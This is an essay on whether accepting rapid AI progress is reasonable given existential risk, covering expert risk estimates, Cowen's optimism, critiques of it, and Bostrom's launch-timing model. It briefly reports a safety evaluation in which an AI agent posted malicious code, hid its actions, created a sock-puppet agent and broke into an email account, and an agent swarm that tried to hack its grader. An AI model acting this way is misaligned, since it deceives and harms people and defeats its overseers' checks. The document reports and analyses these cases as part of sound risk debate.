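# Whether accepting rapid technological progress is a reasonable response to existential risk from AI

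## What it means to accept fast AI progress

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically worsens humanity's prospects. Many people who take this risk seriously want governments or companies to slow or stop AI development. Others who take it just as seriously choose not to oppose fast development, and some of them welcome it or work on it. Whether accepting fast development is reasonable depends partly on facts about AI and partly on older ethical questions, such as what people owe to those not yet born and whether anyone is obliged to oppose something they seem unlikely to stop.

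Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. A system is misaligned if either fails to match.

Existential risk includes outcomes that people survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from near-extinction, where the human population shrinks drastically for thousands of years. It also describes a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own future, and a milder loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. The paper does not count loss of control alone as an existential catastrophe. Other writers define existential catastrophe differently, which makes their estimates of the risk hard to compare.

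### The argument that AI could be catastrophic

The basic argument for existential risk from AI has three parts: AI systems will become very powerful, their goals may differ from ours, and we may be unable to stop them. AI companies are trying to match human ability across the board, and they have commercial and strategic reasons to keep going after that. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system is likely to seek power whatever its final goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. High intelligence also doesn't guarantee decent goals, since it seems compatible with nearly any aim, a claim called the orthogonality thesis. If such a system came into conflict with people, it might win because it was far more intelligent or because it ran in millions of copies. Developers might still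 release it because rivals were close behind or because it had behaved well in testing.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument and advise readers to treat it as an attempt to establish plausibility rather than proof. Each step has critics. The philosophers Müller and Cannon think that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the bad ones. Bales and colleagues answer that history includes people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that developers can build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Others point out that even a greedy company has reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it would be bad for business, but a company can only design out the misbehavior it can foresee. Perhaps the most useful objection comes from the AI researcher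 Ben Goertzel, who notes that future systems will have the particular goals their training gives them, so what would be useful for most possible goals may not matter much.

Goertzel's point shifts the dispute from abstract claims to how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts it to score higher next time. The designer does not tell it how to do the task. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the score may not capture what the designer wanted. One system learned to steer a boat in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, the score may be fine, but the system may learn behavior that does not suit new situations. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples while monsters attacked it, learned to collect shields and kept collecting them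 where there were no monsters.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. When the human maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it broke into a maintainer's email. Deceiving people was useful for the agent's task, so this behavior is roughly what one would expect from instrumental convergence. However, this was one episode, and it fell far short of an AI takeover.

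Cappelen and colleagues approach the matter from the other side and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes dangerous. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may arrive with goals that leave people unharmed, or people may learn to detect and disable any system that would harm them. Disaster requires all four to fail, so the risk is a product:

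risk = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives every safeguard an even chance of failing gets a risk of 1/16, or about 6%. To get a risk of 1%, they would need to be about 68% confident in each safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities (a fifth way to survive would lower it), but the arithmetic shows how optimistic someone must be to reach a very low estimate.

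### Where AI stands, and how experts rate the danger

AI progress sped up sharply during 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month that autumn. Developers' ability to control AI has not obviously kept up. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked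 to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals run things on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". A week later, he said in an interview that the risk over the coming year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

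Most experts who have given a figure are less worried than that. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard, whose median fell between 40% and 60%, though people who attend an event on the subject are not a random sample. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of this at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, compared with 2% by 2100 assuming slow progress.

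The estimate of 1% by 2030 and Christiano's roughly even odds differ partly because they cover different events, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. The panel also answered before the summer's acceleration. But much of the disagreement is real. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that estimates range from 0% to 100%, and that domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) differ by about a factor of ten. Some skeptics refuse to give a number. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, describes the view that a valid probability needs past occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out probability estimates for anything unprecedented, including AI turning out fine.

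### Four claims inside "acceptance"

Suppose that a person grants that the danger is substantial and still accepts fast AI progress. That person could be asserting any of four things:

1. Fast progress will happen whatever we do. This is a prediction.
2. Fast progress is good on balance. This is an evaluation.
3. Nobody is obliged to oppose it. This is a claim about duty.
4. One may help it along, or even should. This is a claim about conduct.

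People often slide from one to another, and the slide does a lot of the persuading. Yet each can stand alone.

Accepting fast AI progress as a prediction doesn't require approving of it. Someone can believe that rivalry between companies and states makes fast AI unstoppable and also think it the worst thing that has ever happened, just as a person can be sure that a hurricane will make landfall without wanting it to. The reverse, favoring fast AI without believing it is unstoppable, is common in politics. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, "whoever wins AI, wins", which is a judgment that speed is good for the United States. That judgment doesn't depend on the prediction, and using it to reject a slowdown is slightly at odds with the prediction, since there is no point in rejecting a slowdown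 that could not happen.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable. Palladium's essay on accelerationism, *Make Yourself Human Again*, accuses some enthusiasts of calling AI inevitable in order to demoralize their opponents. If enough people believe that resistance is useless, few will resist, and the prediction of inevitability will help make itself true.

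A person could accept the third claim, about duty, and reject the other three. Suppose a schoolteacher thinks that AI is moving dangerously fast and that governments could slow it, and she would never take a job at an AI company. But she sees people who campaign against AI the way she sees people who donate a kidney to a stranger. She admires them and doesn't think that those who do neither have done anything wrong.

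The fourth claim produces the strangest cases. *Make Yourself Human Again* describes the "doomer accelerationist", who works at a big AI lab, believes the work will probably kill everyone, and thinks that speeding it up is the best or only response available. This person sometimes hopes that faster work will reveal how to control AI, and at other times just cannot think of anything else to do. The description comes from a critic and may be a caricature, but milder versions are easy to find. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools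 needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, which their own employers were racing ahead with.

Amodei also accepts that AI is coming but thinks progress must slow, and his company continues to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Many arguments for acceptance support only the claim that AI is coming, not the claim that it must come quickly. For example, an argument that somebody will eventually build superintelligence does not show that it has to arrive in 2027.

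None of the four claims implies the next without a further premise. A duty to try would be hard to defend if effort could change nothing, but the prediction is seldom that strong. A five-year delay may be achievable even if a permanent ban is not. The step from the third claim to the fourth is even weaker. A bystander may have no duty to jump into a dangerous river to save a drowning stranger, but that does not make it permissible to push people in.

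### Whose interests count

Whether fast progress is good on balance also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the loss from extinction includes everyone who would otherwise have been born as well as everyone alive.

The person-affecting and impersonal views both treat human extinction as terrible, but they differ over how much delay is justified to reduce the risk of it. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to hurry. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If fast AI brings cures sooner, each year of delay means the deaths of some people alive now whom those cures would have saved. On a person-affecting view, those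 deaths may outweigh a small reduction in extinction risk. On an impersonal view, the same reduction protects a future that could contain vastly more people than are alive today, which can seem to justify even a long delay.

### The positions and the disputed questions

Defenders of fast AI progress give different reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for optimism because nobody can predict where a technology like this will lead. Other writers hold that people alive today should take the gamble for their own sake, since they will die anyway without it. A few would be content to see AI replace humanity. Opponents of all these views think a risk this large calls for resistance. Others take a middle position, expecting advanced AI to come regardless and wanting to shape how it comes.

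Much of their disagreement is about whether faster progress lowers or raises the total risk, counting the other dangers that AI might help to remove. They also disagree about whether history shows that useful technologies cannot be stopped, as the start-up Mechanize has claimed in an essay, and about whether anyone could slow or stop AI now. People in the industry face the question of whether "someone else will build it anyway" excuses taking part, and everyone faces the broader question of whether a person must resist when resistance will probably fail.

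## The case for optimism when the future cannot be predicted

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, defends fast AI progress without promising that it will go well. He made his argument in the essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cowen (2023) expects AI to upend many lives and thinks nobody can know how it will end, and he treats that ignorance as a reason to go ahead.

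### Cowen's argument

The essay is informal, but its reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, printing or fossil fuels would eventually do, and nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such radical technologies.
2. AI is a technology of this kind. Every specific forecast about it is therefore improbable, including the forecast that it kills everyone.
3. The calm in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
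4. AI at least offers benefits in return for the upheaval.
5. So we should "take the plunge".

Cowen's main example is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and had some part in Europe's wars of religion. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose the press "in a heartbeat", although nobody in Gutenberg's day could have made the case for it.

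Cowen also offers an explanation for why thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story that ends in destruction is shorter and much easier to tell than one in which thousands of institutions adapt and keep working. The longer someone reasons about a wide-open future, the gloomier they get, and he thinks this reflects how such reasoning works more than it reflects the world.

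The third step answers the objection that people shouldn't accept rapid AI progress without knowing whether it will end safely. Cowen replies that they can't avoid radical change. He argues that Americans have enjoyed two unusual conditions, their country's dominance abroad and the absence of radical technological change at home. He thought AI was about to bring such change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. He therefore sees the choice as between upheaval that brings benefits and upheaval that doesn't. In his view, AI could make intelligence cheap, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. He saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, but he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

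### Does ignorance make disaster unlikely?

The second step drew the sharpest reply. The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that the future will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander looks for a better argument behind Cowen's words and tests three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

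Perhaps Cowen means that human extinction is only one of very many possible futures. By that reasoning, the aliens on the ship might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and if killing us is one of a hundred equally likely possibilities, the chance of it is only 1%. But anyone can lower that number by inventing more harmless aliens, without knowing anything about the ship.

A simpler problem is that scenarios that are each improbable can be probable as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for AI to develop. Cowen is right that each one is unlikely, at 0.1%, but if 300 of them end in extinction, the risk of extinction is still 30%. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be nearly certain of losing. People who worry about AI are usually making a similar claim about the outcome. They think that systems far more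 capable than people, with goals of their own, would probably end up in control by one route or another. They may be wrong, but the difficulty of predicting the route doesn't show that they are.

Perhaps Cowen is relying on a track record. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed everybody. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times, and each time its predecessor has died out. He argues that either side can choose a history that suits it and must then defend the choice. The record of inventions has a further weakness, because survivors will always find that no past invention killed everyone, however lucky they have been.

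The last candidate is a rule that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it is real. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors took the lack of studies showing that the virus spread between people as a sign that it did not.

These replies work, but Alexander goes too far when he holds that somebody with no information should assign a probability of 50%. That rule has the same fault as counting aliens. A completely ignorant person would answer 1/2 when asked whether AI will cause extinction. If the options were extinction, permanent disempowerment or neither, the same person would give extinction 1/3. Complete ignorance therefore doesn't justify a high probability of extinction any more than a low one.

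In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) starts from roughly the same uncertainty as Cowen but draws the opposite conclusion. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. It is far from clear that they can, but uncertainty is a good reason to investigate when a mistake could do so much harm.

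### What history supports

Cowen complained that the early replies to him, by Alexander and by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, ignored history and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner tries to address both in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He accepts that historical reasoning is the right method but chooses a different precedent, nuclear weapons. He argues that human-level AI would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers on call, and that somebody could set them to work on a biological weapon. He concludes from the Cold War, when stray geese could set off early warning systems, that whoever builds such a weapon must be able to control it reliably. Developers don't yet know how to do that with AI. His argument doesn't depend on a detailed story about how things go wrong.

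Surprises can also be bad. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls Admiral William Leahy, who said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but the idea that two pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the new physics. If radical technologies are as hard to predict as Cowen thinks, we should doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

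Some effects of fire could have been predicted. A person watching the first campfires could not have imagined steel, but they might have guessed that the animals who controlled fire would come to dominate the ones who didn't, and that this would go badly for some of the others. Forecasts of AI takeover are about as specific as that guess.

Aschenbrenner also criticizes Cowen's record on AI. A year before the essay, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had argued that human-level AI might come soon, and Cowen had answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Aschenbrenner says the people who were right about AI progress are the same people who now worry about controlling it. Their record is some reason to take that worry seriously, but a weaker one than he suggests. Extending a trend in what AI can do is easier than predicting how a society will cope with it, and skill at the first may not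 carry over to the second.

Cowen himself makes an exception that is now more important. He says that people can predict the short-term effects of a technology, though imperfectly. In 2023 this exception did little to weaken his argument, because many people thought the danger was decades away. But Paul Christiano's latest estimate of the risk of AI takeover covers only the coming year, which makes it a short-term forecast. It may be badly wrong, but Cowen cannot use his own rule to dismiss it without examining it.

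### Between standing still and plunging

Aschenbrenner accepts the third step of Cowen's argument and also thinks it unrealistic to halt AI, but he denies that simply going ahead is the only option left. He compares the situation to the pandemic, when some people wanted to lock down indefinitely and others wanted to let the virus spread, while the most useful response was to develop vaccines very fast and take voluntary precautions in the meantime. He recalls that in March 2020 Germany's health minister switched within about two days from saying that Covid was nothing to worry about to saying that it was inevitable, and concluded both times that there was nothing to do. For AI, Aschenbrenner proposed a crash program of alignment research, together with independent audits that a dangerous model would have to pass before release. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only about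 5% over 20 years, so a person can think it reckless to simply go ahead without being a pessimist.

The end of the calm means that some upheaval is coming, but it doesn't determine how fast AI must arrive or how well developers must understand it first. If everyone will eventually have to live with advanced AI, that is an excellent reason to examine it for dangers beforehand. Cowen could argue more strongly that people are also in danger without it, which is the idea behind Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery.

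Even then, it would matter how the dangers compare. Losing American dominance would be serious for Americans and perhaps for many others, but people would survive it and could respond to it. If the upheaval from AI includes a real chance of extinction, "at least we get something for it" is a poor consolation. To show that the trade is worth making, Cowen has to give some idea of how likely the bad outcome is, which he has said is impossible.

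### Whether agnosticism can recommend anything

Cowen's conclusion has the same problem. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI can help with other existential risks and that waiting would give China the lead. These are forecasts about a radical technology. If nobody can make such forecasts, he can't use them, and a consistent agnostic about AI would have no grounds to argue for or against going ahead. If he can make them because they are broad or concern the near future, then other people can make broad or near-term forecasts of disaster, and the dispute again depends on weighing the evidence.

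I think he could make a better argument. If the distant effects of both going ahead and holding back are unknowable, then for every story in which AI ruins the far future, somebody can tell another in which the lack of AI does. When we have no reason to believe one story more than the other, they cancel out, and we should decide by the effects we can foresee, such as new medicines, higher incomes and cheap expert advice. This argument avoids Alexander's fallacy because it depends only on the remote dangers of the two choices being evenly matched, not on doom being unlikely.

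A point from the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, supports this argument. Smith notes that one can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from many technologies. Genetic engineering might kill us, social media might wreck our societies, and video games might absorb people so much that they stop having children. A society that halted whenever someone told such a story would never invent anything, so societies need some threshold for taking these stories seriously. Cowen can be read as setting a high one.

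The cancelling argument works only if the two sides are balanced, and with AI they don't appear to be. The worry about AI rests on mechanisms that researchers can study, such as training that rewards a system for high scores however it gets them. Many of the people who build AI share the worry, whereas few printers had such fears about the printing press. To restore the balance, Cowen would need to describe a comparably concrete way that slower AI progress could lead to extinction. The obvious candidates are pandemics, nuclear war and the other dangers that AI might help prevent. Agnosticism can't settle whether these dangers are large enough, because that depends on the evidence.

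Cowen's own philosophy also makes his position harder to defend. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he recommends lasting economic growth as the most dependable way to do good over the long run, partly because other long-run effects are hard to foresee. He also gives the distant future great weight and asks what would make civilization more stable. Someone with those commitments should be unusually unwilling to accept a moderate chance of ending civilization in exchange for faster growth.

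### What Cowen has said since

Cowen has not stayed agnostic. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarizes his appearance that May, when he asked people worried about AI for a more convincing case and objected that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records that he also challenged them on the podcast to produce a mathematical model of the risk. The request is fair, but it is odd coming from someone who thinks nobody can foresee such futures, because if he is right, no model should persuade him.

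Nielsen explains why the request for a detailed scenario is also hard to meet. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A compelling argument would change what people do, and so might prevent the disaster it describes. The most persuasive evidence would be a workable plan for killing everyone, which sensible people don't publish. So the lack of a detailed scenario is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nielsen concedes that it's reasonable to want more than intuition, since the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons gave specifics. The worry about AI would be easier to assess if its defenders could do the same.

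By 2026 Cowen was making specific forecasts of his own. In May he told a conference in New York that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026). He expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's boost to economic growth, which would rise from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, according to a keynote description reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest AI systems are "very western", which he considers perhaps the greatest soft-power victory in history. In an August column for The Free Press, he recalled answering "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

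These views are fairly consistent with one another. They describe a powerful technology that societies absorb gradually and that favors the West, and someone who believed all this would be right to feel fairly relaxed. But they are a forecast, and like any forecast, they could be wrong.

Also in August, Cowen (2026) argued in *Mistakes in financial economics* that people worried about AI don't believe their own forecasts. He suggests they should spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on put options, which pay off if the market falls a long way. Few of them do, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety mostly advise him to bet on a boom. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he did well out of it. They believe that AI will transform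 the economy and that it might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor.

One objection is that investors can't collect on their puts if they are dead. Cowen replies that most disasters would pass through frightening stages in which the puts pay off. That is plausible for some disasters, but a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give investors no such warning. In any case, the test measures sincerity, and an insincere person can still have a sound argument.

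### Optimism about the odds and optimism as resolve

In his 2023 essay, Cowen says that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. The philosopher Karl Popper partly supports him. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that large-scale prophecy is impossible because the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. But he distinguished prophecy from the predictions engineers make, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. A warning that a certain way of training AI tends to produce systems that cheat is much closer to an engineer's prediction than to a prophecy.

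Popper also called optimism a duty. He meant that the future is open and depends partly on what we do, so we share responsibility for it, not that things will probably go well. The physicist David Deutsch built a fuller theory on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve, if they find out how. He rejects what he calls blind optimism, proceeding as if one knew that the bad outcomes won't happen. He equally rejects avoiding everything not known to be safe, because a society that stops learning will sooner or later meet a danger it can't handle.

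But even a soluble problem may not be solved in time. Popper and Deutsch both think that knowledge grows when people make mistakes and correct them, and nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Nielsen raises the harder case of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He asks whether science will one day discover them, and thinks it likely under present institutions. Some of these recipes may have no workable defense, in which case the only protection would be not to develop the science that leads to them. Deutsch could call that a solution too, although it requires restraint.

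The philosopher John Danaher makes a more cautious case in *Techno-optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He concludes that its strong forms are indefensible, but he thinks a modest version based on human agency may be defensible. In this version, technology can help bring about a better world if people work together to direct it well.

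The word "optimism" covers two different attitudes. One is the belief that AI will probably turn out well. The psychologist Steven Pinker seems to hold something like it. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reports that Pinker sees himself as mainly offering reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. The other is a resolve to work for a good outcome because one is possible. Popper's duty is of this kind, and so is most of what Danaher defends. A person can have this resolve even when the odds are terrible, and it may even survive as hope in someone who doesn't expect to succeed.

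Only the belief about the odds supports accepting fast AI progress. Resolve is a commitment to work on the problem, and the right work depends on the problem. If the best way to make AI safe is to build it and learn from it, a resolute optimist will build it. If developers need another ten years to learn how to control it, the same optimist will campaign for those ten years. Someone working to get a treaty signed is as good an example of Deutsch's attitude as any engineer. Little has to follow from Cowen's starting point, which John von Neumann shared. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, von Neumann agreed that nobody could predict what new technology would do and wrote that "for progress there is no cure". He concluded that safety would take patience, flexibility and a long run of small, correct decisions.

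Good odds alone don't justify rapid progress. Someone who is 90% confident that AI will go well at full speed still has a strong reason to slow down if a slower pace would raise the odds to 95% with tolerable drawbacks.

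## The case that people alive today should take the risk

Slowing down is worthwhile only if waiting doesn't do too much harm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it can do great harm to people alive today. Bostrom did as much as anyone to make existential risk an academic subject, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide audience to the danger from AI. Many of his readers were surprised when Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated that people alive now should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. He argues that everyone now alive is going to die anyway, and that superintelligence might change that. He doesn't claim that the danger is small.

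### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. He might reasonably put it off if a more skillful surgeon will soon be available, but he can't put it off for long. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use, because someone who plays Russian roulette starts out safe and gains nothing by surviving.

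The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

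He takes the person-affecting view throughout, on which extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive at the time. He also leaves out considerations he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and so lives another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

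Let p be the probability of failure. Launching gives people an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they had 60 years left with superintelligence instead of 1,400, perhaps because aging proved too hard to cure, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

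These thresholds apply only if the alternative is never building superintelligence, which almost nobody in the debate wants. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem, by Bostrom's account, to favor building it after a very long delay. The practical question is therefore when to launch it.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose that the risk of failure starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year. After t years it is

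p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t)

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before launch, and 1/1,400 a year afterwards. If developers launch after t years, the number of years a person can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−0.025t))/0.025 + e^(−0.025t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The first part is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

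To find the best date, consider what one more year of waiting does when the risk is 20%. It lowers the risk by about a tenth of 20%, or 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The benefit and the cost almost cancel. The only thing left in favor of waiting is the extra year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or 0.07 points. So a very short wait is best. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the exact condition, where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls:

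p(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19.43%

The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is

t = (1/0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1943) ≈ 0.29 years

The best delay is therefore about three and a half months. It more than doubles, to 8.1 months, if the 10% means that a tenth of the risk disappears each year, as in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This small change moves the best launch date so much because the date hardly affects life expectancy. In the worked example, people can expect to live another 1,120 years if developers launch at once, and waiting for the best moment adds less than two months. Waiting five years shortens their life expectancy by about 30 years but lowers the risk that everyone dies to about 12%. The model therefore gives only a weak reason to hurry, even if we ignore future generations.

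The assumption of a constant death rate matters even more. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year from the start. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but most deaths come late in life, so a short delay leads to far fewer deaths than the model implies. If we put 0.8% into the condition above instead of 2.5%, the risk at which people should launch drops from 19.4% to 6.7%, and the wait grows to about eleven years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive would age and die at a higher rate, but it would be much closer to ten years than to three months. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his specific numbers.

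The best delay also depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. When the starting risk is 5%, which was the median answer of AI researchers in 2023, Bostrom's simplest model never calls for a wait of more than about eight months. When it is 50%, the best delays are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
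| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Paul Christiano gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. Someone who thought extinction was that likely could use the model to argue for a delay of several years.

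### What else changes the date

Bostrom adds further considerations one at a time. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay changes as follows:

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Only the number of years counts | 8.1 months |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years |

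Discounting favors a later launch because most of the benefit of success lies in distant centuries, which count for less, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. A better quality of life after launch favors an earlier one. If life after launch is much better, discounting also favors an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

A better life after launch doesn't always justify launching at once, however, because people also lose more if they ruin their chance of getting it. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good.

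The last row of the table accounts for most people's reluctance to bet their lives on a coin flip that might double the years they have left. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a curve from health economics on which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. The curve assumes only mild risk aversion. By itself, it would still have a person accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many people would refuse that too, and stronger risk aversion would lengthen the wait.

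The risk can still be high at the best launch date. If a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model, with all these adjustments, is when the risk is around 20%, whether it started at 50% or 99%. If half of the remaining risk disappears each year, the best time is when it is about 4%.

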